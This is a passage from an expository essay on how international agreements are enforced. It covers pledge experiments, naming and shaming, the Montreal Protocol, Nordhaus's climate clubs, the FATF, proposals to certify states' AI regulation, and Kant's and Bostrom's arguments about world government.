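Barrett and Dannenberg had found that review raised pledges, so the two experiments seem to conflict. This is possibly because the German students played the real game once and started by choosing a common target, which they could use to guide their pledges. The players in Singapore had no common target and were judged after every round, so a cautious pledge was safer. Del Ponte and colleagues conclude that if the main worry is that countries miss their targets, more peer evaluation could lead them to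 set easier ones.

### One commitment for everyone

In both experiments, each player made an individual promise. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared this approach with two others. Groups of four, whose members had different amounts of money and benefited differently from a shared project, each used one of three procedures. In the first, each member made an individual commitment, as in the Paris Agreement. In the second, members tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each member, roughly as governments tried to do for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. In the third, each member proposed a single minimum for the whole group, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone.

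The third procedure changes what a player gains by being ambitious. Suppose each unit invested costs the investor 1 and returns 0.4 to each of four players. A player who raises an individual commitment by one unit pays 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. But if that player has made the lowest proposal for a common minimum, raising it by one unit makes all four players invest one more unit. The player then pays 1 and gets back 1.6, a gain of 0.6. Nobody risks being exploited, because no one has to invest more than the least ambitious participant does.

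| Average investment, as a share of the best possible | Commitments enforced | Commitments not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each member, agreed by all | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum worked better without enforcement than either of the other procedures did with it. It also gained the most from enforcement, 31 percentage points compared with 11 for individual commitments. That fits the result from Singapore, since enforcing a weak promise adds little.

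Negotiations over separate amounts mostly failed because the players disagreed about what was fair. Only 43 percent ended in agreement when enforcement was available. In another version, where all four players were identical and an equal split was the obvious answer, negotiating separate amounts worked as well as the common minimum.

The implications for nearly 200 countries are less clear. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, one unwilling government can reduce the commitment to almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise this, and suggest that a few large economies start with a common minimum price on carbon emissions and bring in others later through aid and trade measures. Participation in the experiment was voluntary, and 82 percent took part in negotiations over a common minimum, but the students who joined did not have to justify higher fuel prices to voters. Nearly every country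 joined the Paris Agreement in large part because each could set its own pledge.

According to Carbon Brief, around 80 countries backed a shared target outside the formal talks at COP31 of getting 35 percent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. The target applies to the world as a whole and sets no minimum for each country, so a government can support it and leave the work to others.

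### How criticism from abroad reaches voters

The laboratory players answered only to one another, but a government also answers to people at home. Many supporters of the Paris Agreement expect that when foreign governments or campaigners criticise a country for missing its target, its voters will think less of their government, which will then have a reason to do more. The criticism might tell voters something they did not know, persuade them that breaking the promise is wrong, or make them worry about how it will harm their country abroad.

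A pledge may affect voters before anyone criticises it. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 Americans to imagine that the United States had either refused to join the Paris Agreement or had joined and promised to cut emissions by 25 percent. Respondents then chose between policies, including a 25 percent cut that would cost an average household $32 a month and a 10 percent cut that would cost $10. The pledge raised support for the 25 percent cut from 36 to 65 percent, with increases of 26 points among Republicans and 29 among Democrats. Telling respondents that the agreement has no penalties made no difference.

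A weak pledge had the opposite effect. When the imaginary government had promised only 10 percent, support for the larger cut fell to 28 percent, lower than with no pledge. A pledge of 30 percent, which neither policy would meet, was also less effective than a matching pledge, with 57 percent preferring the larger cut compared with 65 percent when the pledge matched it. People apparently used the pledge as a standard for judging policies. If so, the many weak pledges under the Paris Agreement may do some harm by making modest policies look sufficient.

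These are probably upper estimates because, when respondents chose a policy, the survey reminded them which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it. Few voters get such a reminder. Cost also mattered a great deal. At $128 a month, only 45 percent chose the larger cut, even with a pledge.

Tingley and Tomz added foreign criticism in a second set of experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. All 2,884 respondents in the main experiment read that the United States had promised a 25 percent cut. The survey varied what the government then did and whether "many countries" said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

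| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, a government gains 47 points by doing a fifth of what it promised and only 9 more by doing the rest, so a token effort clearly brings the most political reward for the work involved. If other countries criticise the government for falling short and stay quiet when it complies, full compliance earns it about 30 points more than the token effort. Criticism therefore roughly triples the extra political reward for keeping the promise in full.

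Criticism was useful against governments that tried to get credit for half-measures. It made no difference to public approval of a government that did nothing, presumably because most people already disapproved.

Governments can also respond to criticism. When the hypothetical government apologised and promised to do more, it lost 8 points instead of 22 after being criticised for the 5 percent cut. Nobody knows how often the same apology would work. Telling other countries not to meddle was less effective overall, and the government still lost 16 points. It mattered little whether the critics were allies. In a later experiment, the loss was between 13 and 19 points for every combination of critics.

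All these respondents read about the criticism because the survey showed it to them, and they judged a single policy rather than a politician. Elections involve many other issues. Only 17 percent of respondents approved of making no effort, yet the United States has twice elected a president who withdrew it from the agreement.

These results are also in tension with the goal of stronger pledges. In the survey, voters punished a government for falling short of its own promise. A government that fears this can try harder, or it can promise less next time, as many players in Singapore did.

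### Pressure on democracies, and backlash

People who work on climate diplomacy think criticism affects some countries much more than others. In 2023 Dannenberg and colleagues published a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 77 percent supported using the Paris reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected this to substantially affect their own country's climate policy. Those who expected the most effect tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about the climate and ambitious pledges, especially in Europe. Respondents from countries with weak democratic institutions, such as China, expected the least.

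These are opinions, and people who spend their careers in climate talks may overrate what the talks achieve. But they are in a good position to see how their own governments react. David Victor, whose doubts about enforcement by treaty came up earlier, co-wrote the study and now thinks most analysts were too pessimistic about public criticism. The study's example is Europe's response to the cut in Russian gas supplies. Governments had a strong incentive to go back to coal but largely kept to their climate goals, and the researchers think visibility abroad and political pressure at home plausibly help explain this. The high price of gas, which made renewable energy more attractive, may also explain some of it.

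Democracies probably feel this pressure most, because criticism affects a government only when it gets past censors and reaches people who care about the subject and can act on it through elections, courts or protest. A system that relies on criticism therefore puts relatively little pressure on governments that do not answer to their citizens. This is a serious gap for climate change, because China emits more than any other country. The system is also unfair, and voters may notice, because a democracy that publishes honest figures and falls slightly short can attract more criticism than a closed country that promised little and reported late.

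Democracy does not guarantee the result either. The three countries that Climate Action Tracker singles out for undoing climate policies all hold free elections, and voters can press a government to drop a target as well as to keep it.

Criticism can also make matters worse. Tingley and Tomz summarise human rights research that suggests why. The political scientist Rochelle Terman finds that people often take foreign condemnation as an attack on their country's status, and that leaders can win support by defying it. China has answered criticism of its human rights record by accusing Western states of using the issue to interfere in developing countries. Other scholars warn that publicising violations can make them look normal, since a government that learns how many others commit them may feel free to do the same.

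Something similar has happened in climate policy. When fires spread in the Amazon in 2019, French president Emmanuel Macron called them an international crisis. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, accused him of a colonialist mentality, and his government at first refused G7 money to fight the fires. Deforestation fell sharply after Brazilians elected a different president. This suggests that domestic politics mattered more than foreign criticism, though one case cannot prove it.

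The American surveys contain only hints of a backlash. Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval among Republicans by 15 points, a large drop but smaller than the 24 points among Democrats. When foreigners criticised a government that had kept its promise in full, Republican approval rose by 5 points, too little to conclude much from. Defiance helped the government among Republicans and independents but hurt it among Democrats. A leader who depends mainly on nationalist voters could therefore find a quarrel with foreign critics useful even if the country as a whole disliked it.

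Diplomats try to prevent this reaction. The World Health Organization's 2025 pandemic agreement, for instance, states that it gives the organisation no authority to order changes in national law.

### Who supplies the information

People can only criticise a government for what they know it has done. Respondents to Dannenberg and colleagues' survey wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to name and shame governments, but earlier studies found these bodies ineffective at it. Emily Carlton, a co-author of the study, says that these bodies exist to get countries to cooperate and that campaign groups and the media are better at open criticism. This suggests that an official body should publish reliable figures and leave the criticism to campaign groups and the media.

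Some treaties hardly need an official monitor. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues that the need for one depends on whether the people harmed by a violation can easily detect it and whether their own government will take their side. If a country secretly raises a trade barrier, foreign exporters soon notice that they are losing sales and complain to their own government, which has a strong reason to pursue the matter. Trade treaties can therefore rely on companies to detect most violations.

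In human rights and labour treaties, the victims usually know what has happened, but the government that should defend them is often the one that harmed them. A central body can help by receiving complaints from individuals, unions or campaigners, so it does not need many inspectors of its own. When pollution crosses borders, people downwind may have a sympathetic government, but they cannot tell which country's chimneys damaged their forests. European countries dealt with this by setting up a shared network of measuring stations for acid rain.

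Climate change belongs in the same category as acid rain, because a farmer who loses a crop to drought cannot trace the loss to one country's broken pledge. Somebody therefore has to measure emissions centrally. The Paris Agreement relies mainly on governments' reports about themselves, which experts check. Some risks from AI would be even harder to monitor. If a company skips a safety test before releasing a model, the people it endangers may never learn that it should have run one. By Dai's reasoning, a monitor would need access to the company or information from its staff.

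The International Health Regulations, a binding treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO), show how much compliance depends on who checks it. The treaty requires governments to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying one that might become an international emergency. A government may prefer to keep quiet because other countries often respond by restricting travel and trade. After China was slow to report the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, governments rewrote the regulations so that the WHO could also use information from other sources, such as doctors and news reports, and ask the government concerned to verify it. This reduces what a government gains by hiding an outbreak, since others are likely to reveal it.

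Preparedness is harder for outsiders to see. Each government must send in a yearly assessment of its own laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how unprepared some countries were, the WHO added a voluntary external evaluation in 2016. A team of foreign and international experts visits, discusses the evidence with local officials, and scores each capacity from 1 to 5. *Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared the two kinds of assessment and found that governments tended to rate themselves higher than the visitors did. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did the same, though they had much less at stake.

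More than 100 countries have invited an external team, which is a large number for a voluntary inspection. Countries probably accept partly because a low score can support a request for money. A health ministry may welcome criticism that it can show to donors or to its own finance ministry. A country with something to hide can decline the visit, so the countries that accept are not a random sample.

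Independent experts can also measure the wrong thing. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the external scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected cases or how many people died. Richer countries had older populations and counted deaths more completely, which may have hidden some of the benefit of being prepared. But the scores covered laboratories and plans, not whether a government would act on a warning or whether people would trust its advice.

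## Conditional membership, market access and trade measures

A government that ignores foreign criticism may still want access to foreign markets. Other governments can take advantage of this by opening their markets only to countries that meet a standard. They apply the rule at their own borders, so they need no power inside the other country.

Air safety standards are enforced partly through market access. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that American regulators can ban a country's airlines from the United States if its supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country needs a competent regulator if its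 airlines want to reach the largest markets.

### When joining pays

Suppose meeting a standard costs a country *c* and brings it a benefit *b*, and that members reserve a further benefit *m* for one another. The country gains by joining if

*b* + *m* > *c*.

In the polluted-air example, a cut cost a country 3 and brought it 2, so a benefit reserved for members would make joining worthwhile if it were worth more than 1. The cleaner air from other countries' cuts does not affect this threshold, because a country gets it whether or not it joins.

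The benefit reserved for members usually grows with the size of the group. Suppose there are ten countries, and access to each member's market is worth 0.25 to a country that would otherwise be shut out.

| Other countries already in the group | Value of access to their markets | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

A country loses by joining a small group but gains by joining a large one. The tipping point here is four members, above which every remaining country has a reason to join.

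Members must also be willing to close their markets to outsiders. Suppose nine countries have joined and one has not, and each member loses 0.25 in trade by closing its market to the outsider. If this persuades the outsider to join, each member gains 2 from the extra cut in emissions. But if the outsider still refuses, the members lose trade without getting the extra cut, and would rather reopen their markets. An outsider that expects them to reopen may wait instead of joining.

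Each member would also prefer to leave the exclusion to the others. The outsider loses 2 if eight markets are closed to it, which is still enough to make joining worthwhile, so the ninth member can keep trading with it without removing its reason to join. But if five members reason this way, only four markets stay closed and the outsider no longer has a reason to join.

### The Montreal Protocol

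The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by requiring members to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them as well. The treaty also included the threat of a ban on products made with these chemicals. A non-member could avoid the restrictions without joining if it showed that it met the treaty's limits. Dugoua (2021) reports that the production and consumption of CFCs, the main group of restricted chemicals, fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

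The treaty also made it safer to join early. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the members' market was large from the first day. Barrett and Dannenberg describe this as a way of getting past the tipping point in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), discussed below.

Some statistical evidence suggests that it worked. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, by the economist Ulrich Wagner, uses the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he showed that early ratifications caused others because of the trade restrictions. The dates alone cannot prove this, since alarming news about the ozone layer could also have led many governments to ratify at around the same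 time. Wagner's estimates depend on his model to separate the two explanations.

Trade restrictions put less pressure on a country that could make its own CFCs and sell them to a large population. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. Over several decades, the fund helped poorer countries buy the new chemicals and train people to use them safely (Rabe, 2026). These countries also had an extra ten years to meet the limits. The trade restrictions raised *m* in the participation condition, while the money and extra time lowered *c*.

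Divisions within industry also helped. Rabe says that some firms, including major American ones, were already developing and patenting the next generation of chemicals. They had a reason to support the treaty because they expected to profit if it spread the use of these chemicals. It might have been much harder for the protocol to succeed if every producer had stood to lose.

A member that fell behind first dealt with a committee of other members, and could also report its own difficulties to that committee. The possible responses were help, a formal caution, and suspension of treaty rights, including those to trade and funding. Russia cooperated only after an offer of money and hints of trade sanctions.

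This procedure depends on someone noticing the breach. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China was a member in good standing, so the restrictions on non-members did not apply to it. The emissions fell after the discovery and a series of Chinese inspections.

Each tool probably mattered most to a different group of countries. Trade restrictions gave small importers a strong reason to join, while the fund was probably decisive for large developing countries. In rich countries, domestic pressure and firms with substitutes to sell may have been enough. Nobody has measured precisely how much each contributed.

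Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This may be because a regional trade agreement can include environmental commitments and let members retaliate against a breach with tariffs on many kinds of goods, whereas the protocol's own restrictions cover a narrow group of products. But governments that sign such agreements may also be more cooperative in general.

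### Climate clubs

Fossil fuels are a much larger part of the world economy than CFCs were. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) asks whether a trade penalty could hold together an agreement on climate change. He starts with how countries act without an agreement. A country with a tenth of the world's output suffers roughly a tenth of the damage from its own emissions. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, that country will act as if it did only $2.50.

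Small groups of countries can improve on this, but not by much. If two countries cooperate, each considers the damage its emissions do to the other, and both gain. As more join, each member has to cut emissions further beyond what it would choose for itself, and is more tempted to leave. In Nordhaus's simplest model, ten identical countries end up in five pairs and set a carbon price at one fifth of the level that would be best for all ten.

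He therefore proposes a club whose members keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 countries and regions, looking for groups that no member would want to leave and no non-member would want to join.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Result with tariffs |
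|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at a tariff of 10% |

Without a tariff, no region joins the club, whatever minimum carbon price it sets. The club also fails when that minimum is too high. In Nordhaus's basic model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so a 72 percent cut costs 16 times as much as an 18 percent cut. A higher minimum makes joining more expensive but doesn't raise the tariff's cost to outsiders, so many countries would rather pay the tariff. A $100 minimum can therefore produce a lower average carbon price than a $50 minimum with the same tariff.

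Nordhaus works through whether the United States would join at a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 percent, assuming all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit of reduced climate damage | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
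| Join, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside, but with the tariff it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of that difference comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by charging tariffs on countries still outside, and this gain disappears once everyone has joined. Nordhaus separately estimates that a 2 percent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

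The tariff is supposed to overcome members' reluctance because those who impose it benefit from it. A large buyer that charges a small tariff can push foreign sellers to lower their prices, so the sellers bear part of the cost. This works only if the other side does not retaliate with its own tariffs. Nordhaus assumes that governments would first change international trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate lacks credibility, because a country normally refrains from imposing tariffs only when others do the same.

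The costs also fall unevenly. South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, joined in 45 percent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 88 percent for Canada. South Africa would prefer a minimum carbon price of $9, while the European Union would prefer $38. Nordhaus suggests exempting countries below some income level. He also warns that the club could damage a trading system that took decades to build, and presents the club as an illustration rather than a draft treaty.

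A charge on the carbon in each imported product would be easier to defend as fair treatment of domestic firms. The European Union is introducing one for steel, cement and a few other goods. But Nordhaus finds that such charges do little to make countries join, since most emissions do not come from producing exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

### Kyoto and the freedom to leave

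The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions limits for richer countries, included a penalty for exceeding them. A country that missed its target for 2008–12 would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it. But a country could avoid the penalty by refusing a target for the next period, or by withdrawing from the protocol with a year's notice.

Canada was far above its Kyoto Protocol target and announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister said that compliance would have meant paying about 14 billion Canadian dollars for emissions cuts in other countries. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new targets, and the United States had never ratified it. Nordhaus said in a 2014 lecture that "there were no penalties for dropping out," as reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties*.

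A penalty can therefore work only if it is no larger than what a country would lose by leaving. If withdrawing would lose a country 5, a fine of 10 will not make it comply, because it can leave instead. A larger fine may do harm by giving it a reason to leave sooner. When Nordhaus started his model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the group collapsed every time. The model assumes that governments care only about national economic welfare, so its result for Kyoto was bound to be pessimistic, but it was close to what happened.

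### Linking trade to a shared good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg allowed for retaliation and tested what happens when groups can choose whether to link trade to a shared good. In the main versions of their experiment, 400 students at two German universities played in groups of five. In each round, a player could either keep 5 tokens or contribute to the shared good, which gave everyone 2 tokens. Trade with each of the other players was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 in others.

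If a group kept trade separate from contributions, everyone received the full benefit of trade, and each player did better by not contributing. If the group linked them, contributors traded freely only with other contributors, and non-contributors only with one another. When trade is worth 3 and three of the other four players contribute, a player gets 17 tokens by contributing and 14 by not contributing. When trade is worth 1, the player gets 11 by contributing and 12 by not contributing, and does better by contributing only if all four of the others contribute.

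After five rounds without linkage, each group voted on whether to link for the next five. Each group held four such votes. In some groups, a single player's vote imposed linkage on everyone. In others, linkage required three votes when trade was worth 3 and four when trade was worth 1, and if it passed, everyone who had voted for it had to contribute.

| Value of trade, and who could impose linkage | Groups that linked at the first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups that linked at the last vote | Contributions in those groups |
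|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens, any one player | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 tokens, a committed majority | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 token, any one player | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| 1 token, a committed majority | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Linkage worked well when trade was valuable, regardless of how the group had chosen it. When trade was worth little and one player could impose linkage, all the groups tried it immediately and many failed. They averaged 10.8 tokens per player per round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned before. Groups that failed seldom recovered. Majorities were slower to try linkage, but when they did, it nearly always succeeded. The commitment seems to have mattered, because in further tests a majority vote without a commitment did no better than letting a single player decide.

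The experiment may understate the danger of linkage. The students received the full benefit of trade whenever they kept the two matters separate, so a failed attempt could not start a lasting trade war. They were also all in the same position, unlike South Africa and the European Union. Still, the results favour an agreement that takes effect only when enough countries have committed, as the Montreal Protocol did.

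### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies much less on governments to impose its penalties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) cites it as a case where countries raise their standards to keep doing business with foreign banks. A bank that deals with a listed country risks a fine at home if it misses an illicit transaction. It pulls back to protect itself, so it doesn't need to coordinate with other banks or make a sacrifice for the group.

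There is evidence that this pressure changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF recommends, especially if they were closely tied to international banking. This is what we would expect if banks were causing the change. However, governments on the grey list have already agreed to fix their failings, so some might have passed the laws anyway. A new law also does not show that less money reaches terrorists.

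Nobody decides how large the penalty for being on the grey list should be. Banks may drop whole categories of customers, such as charities that work in war zones, because checking each one costs more than the account earns. Banks may also be slow to return, which would help explain why countries recovered only part of their lost inflows after leaving the list.

Governments can also use the standards against their critics. From 2001 an FATF recommendation described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and governments could cite this when tightening control over such groups. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and campaign groups. Later that year Türkiye passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but which also gave the interior ministry new powers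 to inspect associations and suspend board members facing terrorism charges.

These governments were already hostile to many of their critics, so the FATF probably did not give them the idea, but it did give them a respectable reason. A government could also expect more trouble from the FATF for regulating charities too little than for regulating them too much. The FATF put Türkiye on the grey list in 2021 despite the new law, and urged it not to disrupt legitimate charities.

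The FATF removed the phrase "particularly vulnerable" in 2016 and told governments to concentrate on organisations at real risk. In 2021 it began to examine the unintended effects of its standards, and in 2023 it revised the recommendation again to require focused and proportionate measures. These corrections were useful, but the first came 15 years after the original text, and they do not automatically repeal the laws that governments had passed in the meantime.

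### Certifying states' AI regulation

Trager and colleagues propose applying the same approach to civilian AI through an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt minimum rules and show that it could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

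In one version, a certified country would have to license anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing, as well as the large data centres they use. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ calculations, but expected it to change as developers learned to do more with less computing.

National regulators would inspect the companies, to reassure the leading AI countries that international inspectors would not learn trade secrets and pass them to rivals. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would keep the power to punish them. ICAO offers a precedent for this kind of help. After an audit found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

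The most original part of the proposal addresses members' reluctance to exclude others. A country could keep its certificate only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified countries. In the earlier example, the ninth member saved 0.25 by continuing to trade with the outsider. Under this rule, it would lose access to the other eight members' markets, worth 2, if it kept trading, so it would have a strong reason to join the exclusion.

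However, the other members must then be willing to exclude the ninth. They might exclude a small country, but they would lose a great deal by excluding the United States or China, which make most of the leading models. Trager and colleagues recognise that if one important market left, others could follow. They also cite the 2022 review of treaties to support trade penalties, but the review's finding is about treaties on trade and finance, so it is weak evidence for using trade to enforce rules on something else.

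Customs officers would struggle to apply the import rule. They can check whether a ship has the right tanks, but they cannot see which model helped to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues mention methods for tracking digital products but accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A broad import ban might also break World Trade Organization rules. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish between protecting one's own consumers and trying to force changes in another country. A ban on an unsafe AI product would probably be allowed as consumer protection, but a ban on an ordinary car because of the AI used to design it might not be.

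Export controls are easier to apply to chips than to models. In January 2025 the US government extended its controls for the first time to the weights (the files that contain what a model has learned) of the most advanced closed models, but it dropped the rule a few months later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a later case in which a company could not block users by nationality at short notice, partly because some foreigners were working legally in the United States. The company therefore disabled the affected models for everyone, including Americans, who were not meant to be excluded.

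Certification also requires a fair way to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* already sorts them into tiers according to their rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The top tier requires rules on permissions, human oversight and traceability, as well as some regulatory action. These criteria are fairly easy to check but do not show whether the rules make anyone safer. The FATF faced the same problem with money laundering and now also rates countries on eleven practical outcomes.

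Some AI, such as that used in defence and national security, would stay outside the scheme. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out both areas because countries often exempt them from their AI laws and regulate them through unpublished documents. An international certifier would also be unable to tell whether a country had secret rules for these areas or no rules at all.

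### When a state cannot afford to refuse

A country can legally refuse to join any of these groups, but how free it is to refuse in practice depends on what it would lose. Suppose, as before, that a standard costs the country 3 and brings it 2. If access to members' markets is worth 1.5, the country will join, but it would refuse if the cost rose above 3.5. If access is worth 20, it would accept any cost up to 22. Members could then add demands unrelated to the original problem and the country would still sign, so its agreement would be poor evidence that the standard was good for it.

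The breadth of the penalty matters for the same reason. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions mainly affected one group of chemicals and the products that used them. A climate club's tariff would apply to everything a country sold to members, and an FATF listing can affect anyone in the listed country who needs a foreign bank. For a country that depends on a few large markets or banks, such a penalty is close to a broad economic sanction, even if each member is only deciding whom to trade with. From that country's perspective, conditional membership is then no longer a form of limited enforcement.

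Dependence does not always give members this power. Hoffman and colleagues note that a US ban on meat imports could pressure only the 34 countries then allowed to export meat to the US. They also warn that attaching conditions to aid can impose the same policy on countries with different needs, and that sanctions harm the most vulnerable people most.

Members can reduce the pressure on poorer countries without giving up the standard, as the Montreal Protocol did with its fund and longer deadlines. The FATF moved partly in this direction in 2024, when it decided that it would not normally prioritize the least developed countries in its listing process unless they posed a serious risk.

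## Whether weak international bodies protect democratic freedoms

A country that depends on a few large markets may have little choice about joining a group that controls access to them. But it keeps its own police, courts and elections, which it might lose under a world government. Many people therefore think weak international bodies are safer for freedom than strong ones.

### Kant and the fear of a world state

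In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that free states form a league to end war among themselves. Members would keep their own governments, and the league could not force laws on them. Kant thought that, in theory, states should accept common, enforceable laws, as individuals do when they form a state. But he expected them to refuse, and he admitted that a league alone would always leave some danger of war.

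Kant also feared that a world state might become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. Scholars disagree about what worried him. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reports that Pauline Kleingeld thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by violence, while Arthur Ripstein thinks he was rejecting colonialism. Fang replies that Kant believed most ordinary states had also begun in violence and could still reform themselves.

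In Fang's reading, a world state would lack the foreign rivals and the public debate that make reform possible. A ruler with foreign rivals needs a prosperous country, and so has to leave people enough freedom to trade, which also helps them become politically informed. Public debate restrains those in power, but few people would keep it up in a world state because its business would be so remote from daily life. The claim about rivals is debatable, because governments also use foreign threats to justify secrecy and repression.

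Philosophers call the general worry the tyranny argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. The law professor Ilya Somin gives a modern version in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. People can sometimes escape a bad government by emigrating, but nobody could emigrate from a world state. They could vote against it if it stayed democratic, but one vote among billions would matter so little that most people would have no reason to study its policies. If it became a dictatorship, no foreign power could overthrow it, and no freer country could set an example for its subjects. If a democratic world state had a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, the chance of this happening within a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

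Somin thinks agreements between states can solve most shared problems without this risk, and cites the Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization. But both rely on trade penalties, so they are evidence for narrow enforcement rather than no enforcement.

### Bostrom's case for stronger powers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to want much stronger authorities. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

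Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder regardless of the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 people would still be able to destroy a city each.

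Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual or solve the gravest problems among themselves. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

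To deal with dangerous individuals, states would need what he calls preventive policing, the ability to catch people while they are still preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 per person, the system would cost the world a little over $1 trillion a year.

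Policing by individual states would not be enough if one of them refused to take part. Bostrom considers a biological weapon that a single person could use to kill billions. He writes that a state unwilling to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. The state would then be in breach because it protected a democratic freedom, and an international body that could only criticize or expel it probably could not make it comply.

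Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to give anyone such powers after a specific danger appeared. The superpowers spent decades under the threat of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that this could make oppression more likely.

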